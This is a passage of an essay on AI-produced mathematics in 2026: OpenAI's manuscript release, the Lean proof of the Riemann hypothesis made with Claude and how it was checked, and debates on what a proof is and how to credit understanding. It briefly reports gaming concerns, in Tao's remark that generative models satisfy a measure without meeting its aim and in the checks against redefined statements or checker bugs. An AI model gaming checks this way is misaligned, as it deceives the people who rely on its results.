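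This method takes about 2^(0.5n) steps, and OpenAI's manuscript reduces that to 2^(0.49n). For 100 numbers, the count drops from 2⁵⁰ to 2⁴⁹, so a program would run at most twice as fast, and it could run slower if each step takes longer. Knowing the new exponent is almost no use by itself, but a specialist would want to know how the model beat the method of splitting the numbers in half, since the same idea might speed up other searches. To find out, somebody has to read the proof and explain it.

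Khot's conjecture was valuable as a statement because people had spent more than twenty years working out what would follow from it, whereas few had done the same for a slightly smaller exponent. Klainerman, who accepts that many of the October results are correct, adds that a proof may settle a conjecture through a new idea, a powerful extension of known methods, or a computation that was previously out of reach. Readers cannot tell from the titles in a catalogue which of these a manuscript contains.

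### How long the reading would take

To estimate the work roughly, suppose that two people look at each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, and that each person needs two hours to decide whether it deserves attention, 40 hours to check the argument, or 200 hours to learn it well enough to explain it and use the method elsewhere. The 200-hour figure is plausible, given that Lei and Ren spent two months on 166 pages.

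Suppose also that a small field receives ten of the manuscripts and has 20 people qualified to read them. After their own teaching, research and refereeing, each can spare four hours a week, for a total of 80 hours.

| Task | Hours per reader | All 719 manuscripts | Ten manuscripts | Time for the small field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look through | 2 | 2,876 hours | 40 hours | half a week |
| Check | 40 | 57,520 hours | 800 hours | 10 weeks |
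| Learn | 200 | 287,600 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 weeks |

At 1,800 working hours a year, checking everything would take about 32 person-years, and learning everything would take about 160. OpenAI estimates that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If that means three hours for each of the 372 problems, the successful runs total about 1,100 hours.

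Lean can greatly reduce the time for checking. If all ten manuscripts had complete formal proofs, and each reader needed five hours to confirm that the formal statement was the right one, the field would finish checking in a little over a week instead of ten weeks. But it would still need 50 weeks to learn the proofs. If ten more manuscripts arrived every six months, its readers would have 2,080 spare hours for 4,000 hours of work, and the backlog would grow with each batch.

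Mathematicians in the field could skim the ten proofs, choose the best two and learn only those in about ten weeks. Mathematicians have always handled having too much to read this way, but it works only if they can identify the best papers from a quick look. AI-written papers make that harder because, as Tao pointed out, the text is equally smooth at the easy steps and the hard ones.

Outsiders can count the revisions and withdrawals in OpenAI's repository, but they can't tell from these counts how many manuscripts anyone has read to the end, refereed or simplified. Within three days of the release, more than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions, using words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", but they can't have been judging more than a small part of the 722 manuscripts.

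### What a paper is for

A published mathematics paper used to announce a theorem, give its author credit, and provide good evidence that at least one person understood the proof, because somebody had to write it. Paper mills had already let people take credit for papers they didn't understand, but they seldom sold a correct proof of a hard theorem. OpenAI's manuscripts announce hard theorems without a human author who has understood them.

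In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) argues that checking correctness was never the main purpose of publishing. Most papers do not settle a famous question, so their authors have to convince people that the question they address is worth asking. Lehalle recalls that before he and Pierre Cardaliaguet published a joint paper in 2018, the editors mainly wanted to know whether the theory and its application should be separate papers, and did not dispute the proofs. He and Cardaliaguet kept them together because the application showed why the theory was worth publishing.

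Lehalle divides what an author communicates into two parts. One is the "intension", spelled with an s as in logic, which is the choice of problem and the author's angle on it. His example is Pythagoras's theorem. To prove it by areas, we put four copies of a right-angled triangle with sides a, b and c into a square of side a + b. We can arrange them to leave uncovered either a tilted square of area c² or two squares of areas a² and b².

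The proof by ratios starts with a line from the right angle, perpendicular to the longest side, c. This line cuts the triangle into two smaller triangles with the same angles as the original, and divides c into pieces of length a²/c and b²/c. These add up to c, so a² + b² = c². Both proofs establish the theorem, but the second also suggests that we could replace the squares on the sides with semicircles or any other shape, as long as all three have the same proportions.

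The other part is what Lehalle calls the "scientific chain of thought", in which the author divides the proof into lemmas and points out its weak and strong links. A weak link is a step that prevents the result from being stronger, and a strong link is one that others can reuse. In Milojević and Sudakov's proof for First Proof, the weak link is the partial result they borrowed on the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, so a reader knows where to look for an improvement. ProofCouncil's solution did not show readers where it might be improved.

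Lehalle also tries to define both parts formally, using type theory and category theory. He admits he is not an expert in either field and asks for corrections. The informal version is more useful, and an editor could ask every author for it now.

A language model can also write a paragraph about why a problem matters and which lemma is weakest, and OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for ten of the results. Such a paragraph may help the reader a great deal, but it no longer shows that the person who submitted the paper understands the paper.

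Lehalle writes that several journals were so overwhelmed by automated submissions that they suspended evaluating new manuscripts, and he cites the editorial board of *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*.

### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Early-career mathematicians would do much of the reading, and many of them are now less sure that they will stay in academia. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said the probability that they would continue in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

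The survey opened on 17 September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and closed on 8 October. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, so the survey can't measure the effect of the release. Brandenberger and two fellow graduate students at MIT sent the form to colleagues at other universities, and it spread by email lists and word of mouth. People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The three students describe the result as an "informal temperature check" rather than rigorous data collection.

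The question also measured only whether the probability had gone up or down, so somebody whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as somebody who has decided to quit. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reported this in its headline as seven in ten graduate students thinking of leaving, which is more than the survey showed.

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of respondents also expected more difficulty getting an academic post. According to DeepTech, more than three quarters felt less motivated to do research, and more than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it. Yet 62% of those with a subscription paid for at least part of it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. DeepTech attributes this spending mainly to fear of falling behind in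 the race to publish.

The written comments show what it is like when credit no longer depends on understanding. One respondent had "a couple papers" that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and said they were good for a CV, "but I am not proud of them". Another feared that employers would soon expect dozens of papers from people who did not fully understand them. A third thought that AI would solve problems and people would be left to explain the solutions, so specializing in teaching might make a job more secure.

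Fewer young mathematicians would also mean fewer readers. If five of the 20 people in the small field left, learning ten proofs would take 67 weeks instead of 50. One respondent described how people learn to read such proofs. An older graduate student had needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations for a more general version of an earlier paper. The calculations became the respondent's first paper, and the older student became a mentor for the rest of the PhD. AI could now do the same calculations easily, but the respondent wanted supervisors to keep giving such projects to students.

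## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude in about six weeks. He used at least one of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October, a determinant. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his timeline starts with that result and ends on 16 November. On 20 November he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, before anyone could explain it from beginning to end.

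### Zeros and primes

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, in a paper on counting primes. The manuscript is just six pages long, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Riemann's 1859 Manuscript*. He studied the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

For s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that Leonhard Euler had found a way to build the same function from primes alone. The factor 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + ..., which has a term for every power of 2. Multiplying it by the matching factor for 3 gives a term for every number built from 2s and 3s, such as 1/12ˢ for 12. Multiplying the factors for all the primes gives exactly one term for each whole number.

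Riemann let s be a complex number and extended ζ to values of s where the sum has no total. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis says that every other zero lies on the vertical line where the real part of s is 1/2.

Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes. A zero with real part 1/2 adds a wave whose height grows roughly like √x, while a zero with real part 3/4 would add one that grows roughly like x^(3/4). When x grows by a factor of 10,000, the √x wave grows by a factor of 100, but the x^(3/4) wave would grow by a factor of 1,000. The hypothesis therefore limits how far the count of primes can be from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis holds, the error at a million can't exceed about 550.

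Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in a sequence such as 7, 17, 27, 37, as the zeta function is for all primes. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them now hold without that condition, just as the proof of Khot's conjecture had settled many results in computer science.

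### The release and its length

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contains 175,187 files, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. The archive is more than eight times the size of Mathlib. Reading it at one line a second for 1,800 hours a year would take over two and a half years.

In a four-page note released with the proof, Alpöge wrote that he had started from two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right setting for them, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, but he denied that this explained the timing.

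The note also caused confusion about length. Alpöge wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that it would be wrong to post such "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted on X the following Monday that the figure was a joke. "I find big number extremely hilarious," he wrote. Since he couldn't produce anything readable, he had tried to make the longest text he could from the Lean code. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

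We can't tell from either figure how long the argument has to be. Alpöge published neither text, and he added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". But the larger figure, 250,000 pages, had already spread. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had said that it surprised him more than the claim itself. On 4 December, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still gave the length as 17 million lines "or 250,000 pages". A printout of the code with 68 lines to a page would be about that long, which may be why the joke was so easy to believe.

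### How the volunteers checked it

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

| Question | What the volunteers did |
|---|---|
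| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the definition in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Could it exploit a bug in the checker? | Several kernels, written in different languages, checked the export |

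People had to answer the question about meaning themselves. Mathlib's definition, with the lines rearranged, is short enough for them to do so:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The formal statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because ζ has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Without the exclusion of trivial zeros, the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2. The comparison tools rule out a cheat that leaves the statement's text unchanged but redefines `riemannZeta` as a function that is never zero, which would make the theorem trivial.

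The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care because three of them were Alpöge's own, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains. The sum over odd numbers shows what could go wrong:

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + ... = (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s)

The factor 1 − 1/2ˢ is zero at s = 0 and at evenly spaced points directly above and below it. These zeros have real part 0, so they are not on the line at 1/2. Alpöge's statement covers only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. If he had written "at least 0", it would have been false.

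The volunteers also took precautions against the kind of kernel bug that Ramana Kumar had found in July. They ran the checkers on an export that contained only the finished proof, so no program hidden in the source code could interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the independent kernel nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

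Some of the longest runs had not finished on 22 November, a day after the communities declared "full confidence". But by then Lean's own checker had accepted every file, four other kernels had accepted the export, and no checker had rejected anything. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented the checks, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

People could also build on the theorem at once. Volunteers combined it with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality says that for every n above 5,040 the divisors of n add up to less than

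1.781 × n × log(log n)

where 1.781 is a rounded constant. The divisors of 5,040 itself add up to 19,344, slightly more than the formula's 19,237. Nobody had to understand Alpöge's proof to learn that this is the last exception.

### From curves to whole numbers

Specialists understood little of Alpöge's outline. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. But parts of the strategy are clear.

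The starting point is a version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved long ago, about curves in number systems with finitely many numbers. Such a curve has finitely many points, and the theorem gives their approximate number. Sergei Stepanov found an elementary method of proof in the late 1960s. He looked for a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point of the curve, in the sense that (t − 3)² is zero twice at t = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with these repetitions. If it is zero 20 times over at every point, the curve has at most 50 points.

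A zero of a polynomial is repeated if the derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so it was unclear how the method could apply to ordinary primes. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repetition with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift converts one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind, and each lift stands in for one more repetition. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million. In Stepanov's method, the number of repetitions also grows like the square root of the size of the number system.

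The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki built a public atlas of the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into 14 components. It begins with sums such as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, and γ is about 0.577. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For y = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute a total of 9.11. The other two terms subtract the expected total, 7.25, leaving 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays close to log 2π, which is about 1.84, and differs from it by at most about 46 when y is a million.

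The hard part of the proof sets an upper limit on certain combinations of these sums. The limit grows only slightly faster than a square root, and it has to hold over long ranges, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000. If ζ had a zero to the right of the line, the zero would add a wave that grew faster than the limit, and one of the wave's peaks would eventually exceed it. An upper limit is enough because a wave can't have deep troughs without also having peaks. The zeros come in mirror pairs, so a zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7. Ruling out zeros to the right of the line therefore rules them out on the left too.

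The steps from the limit to the theorem are well understood. The difficulty is explaining why the limit holds, where the proof uses the theta lifts and much other advanced mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Even someone who follows the outline could agree with Buzzard's remark, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), that "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

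### Attempts to read the code

Rubinstein posted a 164-page prose guide on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. The guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, is meant as an aid to studying the proof and covers only the original zeta function. It works through the simplest case in full, but the overall argument rests on 13 numbered hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a shorter account, which also lists the steps it assumes without proof.

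On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. It exists in a compact edition and a more readable one. Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day, and all six kernels accepted it.

| Version | Length | Complete proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release | 17 million lines | yes |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 lines | yes |
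| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 lines | yes |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | no, assumes 13 hypotheses |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | no, takes some steps on trust |

Alex Kontorovich's nightmare was a one-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and David Bessis had imagined one of two million lines. The actual proof had 17 million, but five days later there was a version with 76,000. Kontorovich and Bessis were right that a complete formal proof could arrive before any explanation. However, the length of the first version was a poor guide to how hard the proof would be to read, since more than 99% of its lines turned out to be unnecessary. Even so, 76,000 lines of dense Lean are more than most specialists will read.

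Bessis also expected unintelligible proofs to add nothing that people could build on. Yet within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to families of larger number systems, assuming three published theorems. By Avigad's standard, some person or AI system therefore already had some of the understanding. It is much harder to tell how much of it the people involved had, because AI also did much of the shortening and explaining.

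On 1 December the Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof to hundreds of people in the mathematics department's packed main lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By then, mathematicians had an outline, a map of the code and a proof short enough to study. They still lacked a complete prose account that a number theorist could read without relying on Lean for some of the steps. The Jacobian counterexample had a good explanation within two days, but that explanation used only classical algebra. Lei and Ren had needed about two months for the Navier–Stokes proof, even though it came with 166 pages of prose.

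### Masullo's 940 pages

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had reportedly worked on the problem for more than ten years. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil wrote that the work was "all human, with no AI", and that Brian Conrad, whose student Masullo had been until 2019, had studied it closely for months and it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, but published early because of Alpöge's announcement.

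The manuscript draws on category theory and topology as well as number theory. theHigherGeometer, who has worked extensively on such material, thought the last appendix, about 100 pages long, could be cut drastically. Much of it was standard for specialists in those fields, though perhaps not for number theorists.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some may be slips that Masullo could repair, for example by adding a missing condition. But the project also found that the whole claim depends on a single step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

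Robin's inequality shows why this is fatal. A correct 940-page argument that used the inequality without proving it would show only that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the inequality, which mathematicians have known since the 1980s. The hypothesis is now a theorem, so Masullo's missing step, which is equivalent to it, is also true. But the only known reason to believe that step is the proof his manuscript was supposed to rival.

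The manuscript may still offer something the code doesn't, because a person chose each lemma for a reason and can answer questions about it. On the first day, theHigherGeometer planned to read Masullo's pages rather than "something inscrutable" from a company. If the step Masullo needs is more natural than the hypothesis itself, his route could be worth knowing. However, his pages explain how the hypothesis would follow from another statement, but not why either is true.

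The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage wished that Vakil had not posted the draft, because the press turned the two announcements into a battle between humans and machines. Persiflage adds in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Masullo will deserve the praise if he finishes his argument or if his ideas lead someone else to a new proof.

### Whether an unread proof is a proof

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead. He wrote that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but that a proof's existence and its author's understanding are now "quite different things". He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of the Library of Babel and said that Alpöge had found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf, so that everyone could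 now try to read it. He later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive.

Conrad's complaint is about how an author should behave. De Toffoli and Duede go further and deny that Alpöge released a proof at all, since they require a proof to be intelligible and shareable. They argue that a proof gives each mathematician a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word, because in principle she can check every step herself, which nobody can do with 17 million lines.

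But, as with the Navier–Stokes proof, she can rerun the check herself instead of taking anybody's word for it. Readers of ordinary proofs also depend on others. One of Persiflage's readers pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, even though nobody understands the whole proof. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that someone understands, or once understood, each part of it. That is a real difference in who knows why the theorem holds, but a mathematician who uses the classification still has to trust those people.

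Their definition also has the awkward consequence that on 21 November there would have been no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody had a good reason to doubt the theorem. A proof would then come into existence gradually as Rubinstein and others filled in the missing explanations, without making the theorem noticeably more certain. Masullo's manuscript, which was written for people to read and discuss, shows the opposite danger. A leading expert read it for months and remained hopeful, but the Lean project revealed how much was missing.

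The usual alternative is what philosophers call the standard view. On this view, a proof in ordinary prose is correct if it could, with enough work, be turned into a formal proof, and a statement is a theorem exactly when its formal version has a formal proof. Defenders of the view disagree about how routine the translation should be. One of them, Jody Azzouni, uses it to explain why mathematicians agree about which proofs are correct. By this standard, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, regardless of what anyone understood at the time.

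Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, attack the standard view from another direction. They argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, meaning the ability to do what mathematicians want proofs to do. Kempe's 1879 argument about maps was wrong, but it had value because every later proof of the four-colour theorem follows its plan. A correct proof thousands of lines long has little value if it proves a fact nobody needs. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that generating correct proofs "is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics".

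They also reverse the standard view's account of why formal and informal proofs agree. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted. A formal version of an ordinary proof is therefore evidence that the logicians succeeded, and it is generally not what justifies mathematicians in believing the theorem. This is convincing for Viazovska's theorem, which people had believed for years because of her paper. It does not fit the Riemann hypothesis, because the formal proof had no accepted informal argument to copy and, in late November, was the only justification anyone had.

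Their claim about contributions is also too strong for this case. Results that had depended on the hypothesis became theorems, and number theorists learned that a method from the study of curves can work for ordinary primes. They learned this only after people started reading the proof, but people had a reason to read it only because the checkers had accepted it.

Much of the dispute is about the word "proof". Weatherall and Wolfson mention that De Toffoli herself, writing with John Burgess in 2022, argued that many quarrels over the standard view are only about terminology. Avigad, one of that view's best-known defenders, also cares about understanding. So one can hold that the Riemann hypothesis is proved and that, in early December 2026, nobody had publicly explained why it is true.

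The Clay Mathematics Institute has to settle the matter in practice, because the hypothesis is another of its Millennium Prize Problems. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules predate AI and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

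## Proposals for judging mathematics by more than theorems

Journals and hiring committees face the same problem as the Clay Institute when they judge less famous results. In 2026, mathematicians suggested many ways to reward understanding directly, but most would be harder to apply fairly than the old rule of crediting whoever proves the theorem.

### Tao's five versions of the goal

In the essay he developed from his ICM lecture, Tao asks what mathematicians want when they solve problems. He starts with the obvious answer and revises it each time he sees how someone could satisfy it and still disappoint everyone.

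| Goal | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Solve as many open problems as possible | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands them |
| Also communicate them clearly | Nobody uses them |
| Also have other mathematicians digest and accept them | They never reach the textbooks |
| Also make them part of the field's definitive theory | Tao labels this version "final attempt?" |

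The last step matters outside mathematics too. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, Tao says that engineers and physicists won't dig through the latest papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, because "they want the textbooks."

Like Bessis, Tao thinks that solving hard problems used to advance the other goals too. He gives two reasons why AI is likely to separate problem-solving from those goals. Generative models produce whatever looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. AI companies also profit from results they can advertise.

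Tao wants to shift some of the prestige of being first to exposition, refereeing and canonization, but he doesn't say how a committee should weigh them. He does propose a rule that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper attribution. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

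This rule would move much of the work from readers to authors. If each manuscript took 200 hours to learn, OpenAI would have needed 143,800 hours of mathematicians' time, or about 80 working years, before it could publish the 719 that remain from its October release. It would surely have published fewer. Alpöge could not have published the Riemann proof in November because, by his own admission, he had not mastered large parts of it.

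But the rule would do harm if it applied to every public announcement. Alpöge's post on the Jacobian conjecture contained no explanation, and other people found one within two days because they had the formula. The rule works better as a condition for publishing in a journal and receiving credit. An author might still recite a talk that an AI had written, but questions from the audience would often expose this. An author who prepared well enough to answer them all would have learned the proof, which is what Tao wants.

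Tao recommends the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) as a starting point for policy. It came out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Its 23 recommendations mostly concern honesty, attribution and independence from companies. One suggests that professional organizations might require "human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools". Authors could try to meet this requirement by approving a description that an AI wrote, so the requirement would work best together with Tao's talk.

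Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, points out that journals already require authors to say which steps needed new ideas and which were known, and return badly explained papers for revision. By that standard, OpenAI's manuscripts were simply bad papers. But a company that doesn't need journal publications can ignore the referees. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, therefore advises mathematicians to concentrate on hiring, publishing and training students, which they control much more than the companies.

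### Credit for explanations

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, has the best-developed proposal for what to reward besides theorems. In *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sanderson (2026) asks universities to give credit for a "motivated explanation", one that answers the question "how would you think of that?"

The usual proof that there are infinitely many primes shows what he means. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. No prime on the list divides the result, so its prime factors are all missing from the list. The proof is correct, but a reader may wonder why anybody would add 1.

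A motivated explanation could begin with the need for a number that no prime on the list divides. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, all three divide their product, 30, so none of them divides the next number, 31. The new number is prime in this case, but it doesn't have to be. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. The argument still works because it needs only one prime missing from the list, and both 59 and 509 are missing.

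Sanderson welcomes wrong guesses like this one. He uses Michael Nielsen's term "discovery fiction" for stories in which someone starts with a simple idea, finds out where it fails and repairs it. A proof usually starts with definitions, but a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. Such an explanation also shows why the theorem was worth stating.

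Sanderson admits that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." But a reader can ask whether the origin of each new idea in a text is clear, and he thinks this is close enough to a yes-or-no question to be useful. Sanderson also imagines mathematicians treating a badly explained topic as seriously as an open problem, and hiring committees valuing good textbooks (Alonso, 2026, *Reseña de «If math is more than proof»*).

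His example of work that deserves more credit is the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields. Its editor, Timothy Gowers, estimated that it took half his working time for about five years, and said that winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to do such work. Hardy would probably have considered that time wasted. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, Hardy (1940) recalls arguing about the value of criticism with the poet A. E. Housman, who believed that great literary critics were even rarer than great poets. If AI makes proofs plentiful, Housman's view may suit mathematics better than Hardy's.

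An obvious weakness of the proposal is that a language model can write discovery fiction for any proof, since the fiction doesn't have to describe how anyone made the discovery. If universities counted motivated explanations, they might soon have many for each famous theorem but still lack one for a dull result that a specialist needs. Sanderson also checks his own work by whether viewers would feel they could have discovered the idea themselves, but people can feel this without being able to do anything new.

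Explanations can take forms other than text. Stange and Harriss (2026) argue in *Illustration beyond Proof* that mathematicians can learn from the struggles of mathematical illustration, which includes computer graphics. At a workshop in Paris that January, their group discussed what would make an illustration rigorous. A committee would need to know this before it could reward an illustration.

### Credit for what AI cannot do

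Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving a paper no credit for anything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. Suppose an author poses a question, introduces a definition, carries out a long calculation and proves a theorem. If a standard tool can do the calculation and find the proof, the author would get credit only for the question and the definition.

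Guo's method would keep a committee from mistaking an AI's theorem for a person's idea. But the credit left after the subtraction depends on the date of the evaluation. The best score on First Proof rose from six problems out of ten to nine between June and October 2026, so a proof could lose its value while referees were reviewing the paper. A student starting a four-year doctorate would not know what would still count at the end. The credit also depends on how hard the evaluators try to reproduce the work, since almost any author would keep plenty of it if they tried only a single careless prompt.

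Litt thinks it unwise to reward work that models currently do badly, because models improve faster than universities can change their rules. He prefers goals that would still make sense if AI became better than people at everything in mathematics. His goals are to produce and understand good mathematics, and to produce good mathematicians.

The same objection applies to part of the philosopher Toby Ord's argument in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. Ord ranks proof above calculation, and asking questions and inventing fields above proof. He expects people to have deep work of this last kind until AI learns to do it too. His ranking could still be correct after that, but it would no longer be a reason to hire a person.

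### Tests for new ideas

Other proposals try to recognize conceptual work regardless of who does it. In August, Gowers's *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) discussed which kinds of problem suit language models. Gamburd quotes Gowers's standard for something more impressive, a proof whose methods are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

This describes the best human mathematics well, but a judge's answer can change over time. In July, a judge might have failed the Jacobian counterexample because one choice in it still looked like luck, then passed it in August after van Dobben de Bruyn's explanation. Familiarity could also mislead judges, because almost any method looks natural to someone who has taught it for twenty years.

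Peter Sarnak's AlphaZero Test is for AI provers only. He named it after Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The prover would likewise have no access to outside data or theory. It would receive the Ramanujan conjecture as Srinivasa Ramanujan stated it and would have to decide whether it is true.

The conjecture is about the product

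q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴ ...

Multiplying it out gives q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1472q⁴ and so on. Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that for every prime p, the coefficient of qᵖ has size at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 3, the limit is about 842 and the coefficient is 252. Such cases are easy to calculate, but Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof of the conjecture relied on a large theory about shapes in number systems with finitely many numbers. Sarnak predicts that a prover without such theories will fail, and says that theories are "what allow mathematicians to understand and communicate ideas and proofs".

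A failure would support his view that provers depend on concepts people have built, but any individual mathematician would probably fail too, since the proof took many people 58 years. A success would be harder to interpret, because the prover might have invented a beautiful theory or found a long argument that needs none, and somebody would have to read the proof to find out which. Sarnak recognizes the second possibility and says that mathematicians would then have to rethink what mathematics is.

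The test is also hard to run fairly. Today's language models were trained on text about Deligne's work, so a developer would have to train a new prover without it. Giving that prover Mathlib would be cheating, because the library's definitions come from human theory. Gamburd writes that, by Sarnak's classification, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system was closer to Stockfish, a chess engine that extends human chess theory, because the system started from published human work.

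Bessis proposes a Mathematical Intelligence Scale, like the levels of automation for self-driving cars. He imagines a press release announcing that an AI has solved First Proof and reached level 3 out of 10. The top levels should seem out of reach, so that nobody can claim to have finished mathematics. The scale would help journalists put a benchmark result in proportion, but Bessis doesn't define the levels.

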